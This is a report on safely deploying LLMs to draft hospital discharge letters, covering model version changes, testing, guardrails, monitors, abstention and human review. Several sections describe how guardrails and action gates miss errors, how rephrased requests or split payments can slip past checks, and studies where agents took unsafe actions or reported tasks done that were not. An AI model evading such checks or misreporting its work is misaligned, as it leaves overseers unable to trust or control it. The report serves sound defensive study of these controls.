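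On 16 April Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt, including the line "Keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail." Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. In a discharge letter, a limit like this could make the model omit the sentence telling a patient to stop a drug.

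Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected. A hospital that buys a ready-made drafting application therefore needs to know about changes to the application as well as the model. Anthropic published both accounts itself, so they don't show that its service is less reliable than its competitors'.

### What a new version can break

Upgrades other than GPT-6.2 Sol have also made models worse at particular tasks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined the effect of replacing a model with its successor without changing the prompt. The models judged whether search results were relevant. In all six model families, newer versions failed on some items that older ones had got right, and in nearly all families these failures were much more common with one prompt than with another.

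A new model version can also change which users are served worse. In *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what models leave out of medical answers, GPT-4o served laypeople worse than physicians, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 served physicians worse because the models sometimes returned nothing. The samples were too small to establish a trend, but a hospital that had checked only its letters to patients could miss a new problem in its letters to family doctors.

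*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no indicator that works across updates to predict which cases will break. The safest course is therefore to rerun every test case after each update.

Asking for a dated version of a model may not prevent all changes. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment repeated with the same dated version of GPT-4o as the evaluator. The effect under study appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of the eight in June. The paper attributes the difference to an unannounced update to the model. This is only one case, and a change in the serving software might have had the same result.

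### A procedure for controlling changes

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that the buyer decide whether to accept each update. The buyer writes down what the output must do, groups the test cases by risk and blocks an update if any group falls below its threshold. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, follow the required format every time and produce no security violations. Separate thresholds prevent a good average from hiding a dangerous decline in one group. The hospital could use one group for stopped drugs, another for changed doses and a third for weekly methotrexate, with no failures allowed in the third.

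The first step is to pin the version, which means requesting a specific release instead of the newest one. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) also recommends fixing the settings and sending each test case as a separate request, so that earlier cases can't influence later ones. Pinning works only while the provider keeps that version available. According to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the model launched on 16 April 2026, and AWS promises to keep it available only until 16 April 2027. The hospital's audit of 30,000 signed letters needs nearly four months of output, or about a third of that year.

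The hospital then reruns a fixed test set on a schedule and whenever it learns of a change. The size of the set determines what it can detect. With 300 cases and a 2% error rate, the hospital should expect about six errors. If it investigates when there are 12 or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about one run in 50, but the hospital will miss a doubling of the error rate almost half the time. With 1,000 cases and a threshold of 30 errors, false alarms are about as rare, and the test detects a doubling about 95% of the time. Comparing each case with its own earlier results can reveal smaller changes.

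Chishti and colleagues admit that they set their thresholds by intuition. In their small trial, they ran 25 prompts by hand, three to five times each. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but the failure may have been chance, since other prompts also passed in one run and failed in another.

To investigate a failure, the hospital needs a log of each letter's full prompt, retrieved documents, model version, settings, raw draft and any retries. It should log the settings that its software actually sent. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs recorded a temperature of 0 for Claude, but the software had never sent that setting. His program also filled in a default decision whenever it couldn't read the model's answer, and the logs didn't distinguish these defaults from real decisions. The hospital's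 logs contain patient records, so they need the same protection as those records.

The hospital should decide in advance when to suspend the tool. Reasonable triggers include a failed test group, one wrong methotrexate instruction, an unexplained jump in doctors' corrections or an incident notice from the provider. Kellogg and colleagues recommend deciding who will diagnose a problem and who must hear about it, including when a model goes offline. They also want staff to practise important tasks without AI, because a hospital can't easily switch off a tool if its doctors are out of practice at writing letters.

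The contract should require the provider to give advance notice of changes to the weights, system prompt, filters and default settings, and to keep the old version available long enough for the customer to test the new one. It should also require the provider to report faults promptly, though a provider can report only the faults it knows about. In 2025, Anthropic was unaware of its own faults for weeks.

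### Monitoring by capability

A hospital may use one model for discharge letters, clinic notes and patient leaflets. The usual approach is to monitor each application separately. Kellogg and colleagues propose grouping applications by the ability they share, such as summarising, translating or extracting facts, and monitoring each ability across all the applications that use it.

They contrast LLMs with older medical software, such as a model trained to predict sepsis in one hospital's patients. That model gets worse as the patients change, so its owners know what kind of decline to watch for. An LLM wasn't trained for a specific patient population, and its problems are more likely to come from prompts, outdated knowledge or the way people use it. A weakness in summarising could affect every application that uses the LLM to summarise.

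Pooling 333 checked outputs from each of three applications makes the sample large enough to detect a doubling of the error rate, which 333 outputs from one application would often be too few to reveal. Monitoring the applications together can also keep a failure in one from recurring in the others. In a hypothetical case from the proposal, a rare piece of text repeated many times in one patient's notes triggers biased language. The hospital finds in simulations that its other summarising tasks share the weakness, so it adds one input filter for all of them.

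To limit the work, automatic measures and a judge model would screen outputs often, and staff would review the flagged ones. People would also check the judge model regularly. Useful measures include the share of factual errors in a sample, how much users edit the drafts and how many tokens each request uses, since a sudden change in token use may indicate that the model has changed.

Kellogg and colleagues offer a framework rather than trial results, and they leave thresholds and testing frequency for later work. Pooling error rates across applications can hide a fault that affects only one. If three equally used applications each have a 2% error rate and the rate for discharge letters doubles to 4%, the combined rate rises only to about 2.7%. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses may still need their own monitoring, and discharge letters are a good candidate.

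### Approving a person, system, version and use together

Drapeau proposes that each approval cover one person using one version of one system for one task, so a version change would raise questions about the reviewer as well as the software. A doctor may have learned that the old model tends to omit stopped drugs, and may routinely look for them. If the new model lists those drugs but gets doses wrong more often, the doctor's test results with the old model no longer show how well the doctor works with the new one.

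The approved task has to be narrow. Drapeau contrasts finding and summarising old investigations of manufacturing problems with determining the probable cause of a new one. Even if the model and records are the same, success at the first task is little evidence of success at the second. In the hospital, approval to draft medication lists from the record wouldn't cover suggesting new doses.

The workload makes retesting difficult. If 200 doctors sign letters and the model changes twice a year, a half-hour test for each doctor at each change takes 200 hours a year. The hospital could reduce this by running its test set first and retesting doctors only if the kinds of error have changed. It would still miss unannounced changes, because nobody would know that the approval had lapsed. Drapeau is a consultant who advises drug makers on qualifying staff to use AI and so has a commercial interest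 in the idea, but the link between a reviewer's skill and a model's typical errors is plausible.

### Hosted or local

An organisation can avoid most changes by a provider if it downloads a model and runs it on its own computers.

| | Hosted model | Frozen local model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed at most until the provider retires the version | Fixed for as long as the hospital wants |
| Serving software | The provider can change it at any time | The hospital decides when to update it |
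| Repeatable output | Rarely available | Possible, usually at some cost in speed |
| Finding faults | The provider's engineers, with reports from many customers | The hospital's own staff |
| Main costs | Fees, repeated testing and moving to new versions | Hardware, specialist staff, security updates and a model that grows out of date |

Running a model locally doesn't automatically make its output repeatable, because standard serving software still varies the batch size with demand, which can change the results. Preventing this slows the model down, but speed matters much less to a hospital than to a provider. The imaginary hospital writes about 274 letters a day. Even at a minute each, one machine could draft them one at a time in under five hours, so the batch size would never vary. Reusing earlier calculations can also affect rounding, so the hospital would have to switch that off.

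Even when the weights are frozen, a new graphics processor or software version can change how the model's calculations are rounded. Refusing all updates would leave security holes open, so the hospital still has to run its test set after each repair or update. It also has to find serving bugs without thousands of other customers to report them.

The choice also depends on how often each model is wrong. If the local model made harmful errors in 3% of drafts and the hosted one in 2%, the other controls would have to catch 1,000 more drafts with harmful errors each year with the local model. But the hospital's four-month audit could remain useful for several years if its patients, documents and reviewers didn't change too much.

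## Choosing guardrails and measuring what they miss

Freezing the model keeps the hospital's error rate steady but doesn't lower it, so 2,000 of its 100,000 drafts a year still contain a harmful medication error. Guardrails are the first control to act on those drafts, and how well they work depends largely on the kind of rule they enforce. A rule can apply to the form of the text (a dose is within a set range), its meaning (the advice is right for this patient) or an action (no payment exceeds a limit).

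### Matching the guardrail to the rule

Software can check a rule about form without interpreting the text. A schema check confirms that a draft has every required field and that each field holds the right kind of value, such as a number for a dose. A pattern check searches for text in a given format, so it can find "80 mg" and compare the number with a maximum. A database lookup checks that a name or reference in the draft exists, which is enough to catch an invented court case.

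Rules about meaning need a check, such as a classifier, that can handle wording nobody listed in advance. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories, for example safe and unsafe prescriptions. The grounding check in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) splits a discharge summary into small statements and labels each one "Supported" or "Not Supported", according to the patient's record. One statement might be "Bisoprolol, dose, 5 mg, from 3 May".

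A judge model follows a rule written in ordinary language, so it can apply standards that are hard to reduce to labels or comparisons. It can also check grounding. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) includes instructions for a judge that splits an answer into short claims and labels each as supported, contradicted, unsupported or ambiguous. An answer gets the top mark if the documents support more than 90% of its claims. That scale may be fine for comparing models, but it is unsafe for a discharge letter. A letter with 30 statements and one wrong dose is 97% supported and would get the top mark. The hospital should flag any statement about a medicine that the documents don't support, whatever the letter's overall score.

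The usual guardrail for actions is a gate between the model and the software that carries out its requests. The gate allows or blocks each request, such as making a payment or changing a prescription.

| Guardrail | Kind of rule | Example in the hospital | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern or schema check | Form | Every medicine has a dose and a frequency | A wrong dose in the right format |
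| Database lookup | Form | Every drug name is in the pharmacy's list | A real drug that the patient doesn't take |
| Classifier | Meaning | The prescription suits the patient's age and kidney function | Errors unlike its training examples |
| Grounding check | Meaning | Every dose matches the patient's record | Omissions, and errors already in the record |
| Judge model | Meaning | A patient could follow the instructions safely | Errors that the judge fails to recognise |
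| Action gate | Action | No letter leaves without a doctor's signature | A harmful action that the rule allows |

Some rules about meaning can become rules about form. "Never tell a patient to take methotrexate daily" is a rule about meaning if the model writes the letter as free text, because "one tablet each morning" breaks it without using the word "daily". If the software instead makes the model choose the frequency from a fixed menu, a simple check can enforce the rule.

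### What a perfect guardrail would need

A guardrail can err by blocking a good output or by passing a bad one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves when a guardrail can avoid both mistakes.

Here, a policy means the set of all forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Either soundness or permissiveness is easy to achieve alone, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive.

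The theorem is that, for a model that could produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some program, given any text, always finishes and correctly reports whether the text is forbidden.

One direction of the proof is immediate, because a program that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other direction, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a text is forbidden. They can run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until it produces that text. The search always ends, because the model can produce every text. They then give the text and the prompt to the guard, which returns the correct verdict because it is exact. This procedure decides the policy, so an undecidable policy can't have an exact guard.

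Any guard for an undecidable policy therefore also makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of the exceptions and get a program that decides the policy. A sound guard never passes a forbidden text, so all of its mistakes are permitted texts that it blocks.

A filter can always check whether text contains a banned phrase, but whether a computer program will ever do something harmful is undecidable, meaning that no general method can answer the question correctly for every program. For example, a program might perform a long calculation and then delete a patient's file. It deletes the file only if the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary calculation will end. Amer and colleagues show that a policy against false statements of arithmetic is also undecidable.

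#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is less relevant to discharge letters than its title suggests. Real systems limit the length of their output, so the number of possible letters is finite, though enormous. Any finite set is decidable, because a program could in principle look up each text in a table. An exact guard for these letters therefore exists mathematically, but the theorem doesn't show how to build one or what resources it would need.

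The theorem also doesn't set a minimum for the average error rate, because a guard's infinitely many mistakes may all be on texts that the model almost never writes. Amer and colleagues show that, for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some sound guard wrongly blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. It passes the permitted texts on a long but finite list of likely outputs and blocks everything else. Somebody would still have to judge every text on that list correctly. People who rephrase requests to get past a guardrail can also do far more damage than an average error rate suggests.

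The result does mean that no supplier can truthfully promise a guardrail that perfectly enforces any rule a customer might write. For rules that depend on an output's meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "the system must never output X" with a tolerated error rate under stated conditions of use. The hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000 has this form.

### Policing actions exactly

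A monitor can enforce rules about actions without predicting what a program will do. No program can always predict from another program's text whether it will do something harmful, but a monitor can check each request as the program runs and stop the program if the request is on a list of forbidden actions. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact, meaning that it prevents every forbidden action and never stops a program that hasn't requested one.

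The proof requires that someone has named the forbidden actions in advance and the monitor sees every action and can stop it before it takes effect. A bank's payment gate meets these conditions if every payment passes through it with the amount in a separate field. If the limit is £10,000, the gate can refuse any larger payment without error. An AI agent could still send £15,000 as two payments of £7,500, so the bank may also want a limit on the daily total. The gate can also enforce this limit exactly, by adding up the day's earlier payments.

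Neither limit stops a payment of £9,000 to the wrong supplier. The gate enforces the rule exactly as written, but the rule may leave out something important. A gate can likewise ensure that none of the hospital's letters leaves without a signature. But although sending a letter is an action, "no wrong letter leaves" is a rule about meaning, so a gate can't enforce it exactly.

Using a model to judge whether an action is safe loses the guarantee that a fixed gate provides. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) ran agents built on four LLMs through 400 scenarios involving payments, health data, email, files and system administration. Without a guardrail, 10.6% of runs included an unsafe action. When an evaluator assessed each action before it took effect and the agent could then revise its plan, 7.1% did, a useful reduction that still left two thirds of the unsafe runs. Where a designer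 can define "unsafe" as a list of named actions or amounts, a fixed gate is the better choice.

### What a flag is worth

Most of the hospital's rules concern the meaning of a draft, so the hospital has to accept a guardrail that misses some wrong drafts and flags some correct ones. Suppose the guardrail catches 80% of wrong drafts and flags 5% of correct ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
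| Wrong drafts | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Correct drafts | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| All drafts | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

The guardrail classifies 94.7% of drafts correctly, but only about one in four of the drafts it flags is wrong, because correct drafts far outnumber wrong ones. If half the drafts in a test set were wrong, 94% of the drafts flagged by the same guardrail would be wrong. A supplier's figures from such a balanced test are therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms the hospital will get.

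The hospital would have about 18 flags a day to check. Even if staff correctly repaired every wrong draft among them, the guardrail would still miss 400 wrong drafts, 40 times the hospital's limit of ten. If a stricter threshold caught 95% of wrong drafts but flagged 20% of correct ones, it would miss only 100, but staff would have to check 21,500 flags a year, and only one in 11 would be for a wrong draft.

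The hospital also has to measure its guardrail's miss rate. Its sample of 300 checked drafts contained only six wrong ones, which is far too few. Measuring a miss rate of 20% to within about four percentage points takes about 400 wrong drafts, and clinicians would have to read 20,000 drafts to find that many. Planting errors in correct letters and counting how many the guardrail catches is much less work, and most published tests use this method.

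### Measured performance

#### Invented drug names

*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes guardrails the researchers built for reports of suspected side effects. The drug maker GSK, which funded the study, receives many of these reports in Japanese and needs them in English. The researchers trained a small translation model, now well out of date, and had drug-safety experts assess 210 of its translations. About 59% contained an error in a drug name.

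One guardrail used dictionaries to find the drug names in both versions of a report and flagged any that appeared in only one. In a random sample of 20 reports, it caught every drug name the model had made up. That supports the approach, but the sample is so small that the true miss rate could be as high as 14%, even if all 20 reports had contained an invented name.

The guardrail missed some misspelled drug names because it could only recognise names in its dictionaries. If a report spelled a drug correctly in one place and wrongly in another, the correct spelling produced a match and the error got through. The researchers also used the method for side effects, but it often failed to find matches even in the human translations. They suggest this is because the names of side effects contain more ordinary words. A hospital using this method could expect better results for drug names than for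 side effects.

#### Omissions

A reviewer can look up the name of a made-up drug in a clinical note, but an omission leaves nothing in the note to look up. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how much this matters for judge models. They built pairs of clinical notes from recorded or written consultations, with one complete note and one containing a single planted error in each pair. The error was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

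The researchers tried eight versions of a judge that read the consultation and the note. They varied whether they asked it about completeness, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked once or eight times. Counting ties as half, the judges rated the flawed note lower than the complete one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Chance would give 50%.

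In practice a judge is given one note rather than a pair, and results on single notes were worse. The best-scoring version flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a serious weakness, because omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in the three published audits of AI-written clinical notes that Fox and colleagues cite.

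Breaking the question into steps helped, though rewording it did not solve the problem. The researchers had a model list the facts established in the consultation and then check each one against the note, instead of asking whether anything was missing. A version that did this over several requests caught 24.6% of notes with an omission, wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes and named the missing fact. A version that did everything in one request caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

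Fox and colleagues ran their eight basic judges without a reasoning step first, to match typical budgets. A judge from another model family did somewhat better on single notes, catching about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. Stronger judges may narrow the gap, but even the best method in the study missed 63% of omissions.

The hospital can do better for medicines, because its record lists them separately. Ordinary software can compare the drugs before and after the stay, list every drug the doctors started, stopped or changed, and check that the letter mentions each one. It should look in the right part of the letter, because Fox and colleagues found that both of their methods failed when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. If the letter's history says that metoprolol replaced atenolol but its instructions don't tell the patient to stop atenolol, a search of the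 whole letter could miss the omission.

#### Fixed rules and judge models together

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) compared fixed rules with judge models on the same errors. AI agents carried out tasks in a simulated hospital record system, such as ordering potassium for a patient whose level was low. Ghafouri copied correct runs and planted one error in each copy, 416 in all. A rule-based program and six judge models then checked the copies. The table shows the percentage of errors each method caught, using the judges' majority verdict.

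| Planted error | Fixed rules | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 70% | 35% |
| Task reported as done but not done | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
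| All errors | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the judges caught 97%. The rules reliably catch what their designer anticipated, and the judges catch some of the rest. The rules covered patient identity, doses, laboratory checks and reported values, but apparently not codes, so they caught no wrong codes.

The 97% figure probably overstates the performance a buyer would get. Ghafouri used the rule-based program to select the correct runs, so it couldn't raise a false alarm on them. Ghafouri also planted the errors one at a time in short, simulated tasks. Adding more judges helped little because models tend to make the same mistakes.

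The judges' accuracy depended heavily on what they could see. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs and couldn't tell correct runs from faulty ones. They did far better when they also saw the agent's actions and the data from the patient's record. Adding the agent's reasoning made them worse at spotting misreported values. In nine of 40 reviewed cases that judges had passed, the judge's explanation acknowledged that a value contradicted the record.

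Medical training does not necessarily make a model a better judge. MedGemma, Google's medically trained version of Gemma 3, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. Ghafouri also calculated that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would point to real faults.

#### Small differences and natural errors

Guardrails often do worse on the errors that matter most to a bank or hospital, because those errors look plausible. The system described in *FinGround* (2026), which checks financial answers claim by claim against company filings, caught only 71.4% of wrong figures that were within 5% of the true value. A judge or classifier may accept $4.1 million in place of $4.2 million, but a program that extracts both numbers and compares them will flag the difference. A bank should use such a program wherever it can identify the correct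 figure in the source.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than those a model makes on its own. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detection methods on several test sets and found that they did considerably worse on naturally occurring errors. A simple judge model was often as good as methods trained on labelled examples. One method that relies on the model's internal signals couldn't process 14% to 22% of the answers in one test set because the documents were too long. Hospital records are often long too, so the hospital should count any letter that its guardrail can't process as flagged.

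The hospital can first test its guardrail on planted errors, then add real errors that doctors find in drafts. The guardrail's true miss rate is probably higher than the rate measured in the first test.

### Correcting a draft automatically

Some guardrails send a rejected output back to a model for another attempt. Verma and colleagues tested this on answers to questions about health, finance, law and other subjects. Their evaluator scored 4,276 answers from four LLMs for qualities such as reliability, safety and privacy, and 426 scored below the pass mark of 7 out of 10. They then tried three ways of improving the failing answers, with up to three attempts each.

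Asking the same model again without feedback brought 49.1% of the answers up to the pass mark. Telling it what was wrong raised this to 60.3%. A separate model designed for safe rewriting reached 96.9%, but the answers' usefulness fell from 4.70 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. A rewritten discharge letter might likewise pass because it has become too vague to help the patient, for example by saying "Take your heart medicine as your doctor advised" instead of giving the dose.

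Of the 169 answers that still failed after the original model revised them with feedback, 21 ended up worse than before, which is 12.4% of the failures and about 5% of all the answers submitted for correction. Verma and colleagues, who developed the product, scored the corrections with their own evaluator and didn't check its scores against human judgement. "Passing" therefore means passed by that evaluator, and the true number of harmful corrections could be higher or lower.

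Repeated attempts also give an error more chances to get past the guardrail. Suppose the hospital's software redrafts the 1,600 wrong letters that the guardrail caught, and 800 of the new drafts are wrong too because the confusing note is still in the record. If the guardrail misses 20% of those, another 160 wrong letters get through, and the total rises from 400 to 560. The hospital should limit the number of attempts, send the remaining cases to a person and keep the rejected drafts so that the doctor can see what changed.

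### When the system should decline to answer

A system can also abstain and pass the case to a person when its confidence score falls below a threshold. This works only if the score tends to be lower for wrong outputs than for right ones.

The evaluator in *RAIL Guard* gave a confidence estimate with each score. Of the quarter of answers with the lowest confidence, 26.2% failed, compared with 0.56% of the quarter with the highest. Withholding the lowest quarter would remove about two thirds of the failures and reduce the failure rate from 10% of all answers to about 4.6% of those remaining. But the same evaluator produced both the confidence and the verdict, so this is weak evidence that its confidence would predict errors found by a clinician.

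#### Setting a threshold

To set a threshold, the hospital needs drafts that clinicians have marked as right or wrong. It can sort them by score and calculate, for each possible threshold, what share of drafts the system would release and how many of those would be wrong. Statisticians call this selective prediction. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors and more work for staff.

The threshold that performs best on these drafts may do so partly by chance, so the hospital should test it on a new set. Abstention can lower the error rate, but under the zero-failure rule the hospital would still need 30,000 released drafts without an error to claim a rate of 1 in 10,000.

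The result holds only if future cases resemble the test cases. In an outbreak of an unfamiliar disease, for example, the system may make high-confidence errors that the threshold won't catch.

#### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a related method that produces a set of possible answers instead of one. It suits tasks with a fixed list of answers, such as sorting complaints about a medicine into categories.

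Suppose a drug maker has 999 past complaints whose correct categories it knows, and wants the set of categories its software picks for a new complaint to include the correct one at least 95% of the time. It records the score the model gave to the correct category for each past complaint, ranks these scores from highest to lowest, and takes the 950th. If that score is 0.2, the software will include every category that scores at least 0.2 for a new complaint. When only one category qualifies, the software can file the complaint automatically. Otherwise, it sends the complaint to a person.

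The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, but poor scores produce larger sets and more work for people. It requires the new complaint to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning it is no more likely than any of them to have an unusual score. A change in the product or the model could break this condition.

The 95% is also an average over all complaints. It may be lower for a rare side effect, for complaints in another language, or for complaints that the software files automatically. If the software files 60% of complaints automatically and all the failures are among them, the error rate for that group is 8.3%, not 5%.

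Discharge letters don't come from a fixed list. Software can adapt the method by scoring each statement and deleting those below a threshold, but in a letter this could be dangerous, because deleting an uncertain instruction to stop atenolol would replace a possible error with an omission. The software should mark the statement for the doctor instead.

#### Why token probability is a poor score

A model's token probabilities don't give the probability that a statement is true, which limits their use as confidence scores. One reason is that the same fact can be stated in several ways. "Take 5 mg", "take one 5 mg tablet" and "take half a 10 mg tablet" can all be correct, and the model divides its probability among them. The probability of an exact text also tends to fall as the text gets longer. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 99%, the probability of the whole text is only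 37%, even if every word is right. Conversely, an incorrect dose copied from an outdated medication list may have a token probability close to 100%.

Hakim and colleagues measured how widely their model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Translations that experts judged clinically accurate tended to have more spread, so the model was, if anything, more confident when it was wrong. The researchers had expected the opposite. The result came from one old model, and other models may behave differently. An organisation that wants to use token probabilities to flag errors should first check that low values go with errors in its own task.

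#### Measuring refusals

A model that retrieves documents still needs to abstain from some answers. *Confident but unsupported*, a study of liver damage caused by medicines, points out that an answer can cite genuine records and still overstate what they show. A model without documents may also treat a lack of evidence of harm as reassurance. The model should therefore abstain whenever the documents don't support its answer, not only when the search finds none.

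Refusals can also be wrong. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a test based on Korean financial documents, separates justified refusals from refusals of questions that the documents do answer. Similarly, a hospital whose system leaves 10,000 letters a year for doctors to write should know how many of them the system could have drafted correctly.

### Can guardrails catch professional errors?

Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue that guardrails catch obvious harms but miss the errors that lead to legal liability, such as plausible but inaccurate financial advice, a request for confidential information and unintentional discrimination. *Safeguarding large language models*, a survey, gives this argument some support. It compares six guardrail packages and finds that all six address toxic language and hallucination, but only one addresses legality.

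This is a fair criticism of general-purpose guardrails, but an organisation can build a check for its own field. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,001 cases in which a guardrail has to decide whether a prescription is safe for a particular patient. Ibuprofen, for example, is fine for most healthy adults but dangerous for someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin. The prescription is worded the same way for both patients, so a guardrail that checks only the wording can't distinguish them.

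The researchers tested several existing safety models, giving them the patient's details. Llama-Guard-7B caught 0.3% of the unsafe prescriptions. Llama-Guard-2-8B caught 97.4% but also flagged 80.3% of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B did better, catching 70.7% of the unsafe prescriptions and flagging 13.7% of the safe ones. They then trained the models on cases that linked each risk to the detail in the patient's record that caused it, and tested them on drugs that hadn't appeared in the training. Llama-Guard-7B now caught 89.4% of unsafe prescriptions and flagged 6.9% of safe ones. Qwen3-14B, a general model, caught 96.0% and flagged 7.2% after it was trained to write out a check of each type of risk before giving a verdict.

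These are large improvements, though an LLM generated the cases from drug reference works, and medical students checked only about a tenth of them. More than half of the prescriptions were unsafe, which makes flags look more reliable than they would be in a hospital. If the best version performed equally well on the hospital's letters, it would catch 1,920 wrong drafts, miss 80 and raise 7,056 false alarms, so about one flag in five would be correct.

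A guardrail designed for medicine can enforce medical rules without checking medical judgement. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) put an LLM's answers through five sets of fixed rules. One rule blocked requests for data if the patient number didn't match the current patient. Another required any draft that recommended urgent care to tell the patient to seek it. In 2,935 scenarios based on real hospital visits, no answer that broke the rules reached the user, and the guardrail let 98% of answers through.

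An emergency physician then reviewed 30 of the answers that had passed, without knowing the guardrail's verdicts. The physician rated five potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically so. The errors included a misread laboratory result, an unsuitable drug and missed signs of an acute neurological problem. With one reviewer and 30 answers, the true share of potentially harmful answers could be anywhere from 7% to 34%. Even 7% is well above the 0% rate under the guardrail's own rules. Wu and colleagues note that those rules were never designed to catch errors of clinical reasoning.

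Discrimination is even harder to detect, because it may not be visible in any single output. A bank's letter refusing a loan can be accurate, polite and well supported by the applicant's file, even if the system refuses one group of applicants more often than others with the same finances. A guardrail that examines one letter at a time can't detect this, so the bank has to compare decisions across many applicants.

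## Setting up human review that catches errors

The hospital's guardrail passes 93,500 drafts a year, and 400 of them, about one in 234, still contain a harmful medication error. The doctors who sign the letters have to find those errors by reading. Experiments with doctors, and the record of lawyers who filed invented cases, show that people easily miss a machine's mistakes.

### Why fluent drafts are hard to check

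If 200 doctors share the work equally, each reads about 470 passed drafts a year, and two of those are wrong. A doctor can go for months without finding anything worse than clumsy wording, and may reasonably conclude that the drafts are safe. A doctor who misses both errors may never find out, because a pharmacist or family doctor may correct them without telling the hospital.

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that imitated luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Reading a letter is a different task, so these percentages don't apply to it, but the hospital's errors are even rarer.

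At two minutes a draft, reading the drafts takes about 3,100 hours a year, or nearly two full-time doctors. Two minutes may be too little. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded speech, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that pace, the hospital would need about 7,000 hours a year. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians had to edit nearly every draft, and measured time savings were inconsistent. A hospital that bought a drafting tool to save time will be tempted to shorten the review.

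Review can work well when errors are common. *For the record* reports that review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those reviewers saw errors constantly, and a misheard word often looks odd on the page. But an LLM's errors can be harder to spot, because a wrong dose reads as smoothly as the right one and an omission leaves nothing to notice.

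The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described another difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. When a machine does most of the work, its operators lose practice. They still have to take over when the machine fails, which is when they need the most skill, so automation can increase the need for training. A doctor who no longer writes letters may lose the habit of going through a patient's drugs one by one, and so may not notice when one is missing.

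There is little direct evidence that using AI erodes clinicians' skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study. It followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose centres had introduced software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. When working without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. A change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

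### How wrong suggestions affect doctors

The best evidence of automation bias with an LLM comes from a trial that a team in Lahore ran between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on the trial, which gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes each to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources.

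Half the doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three assessors, who didn't know which group a doctor was in, then scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps.

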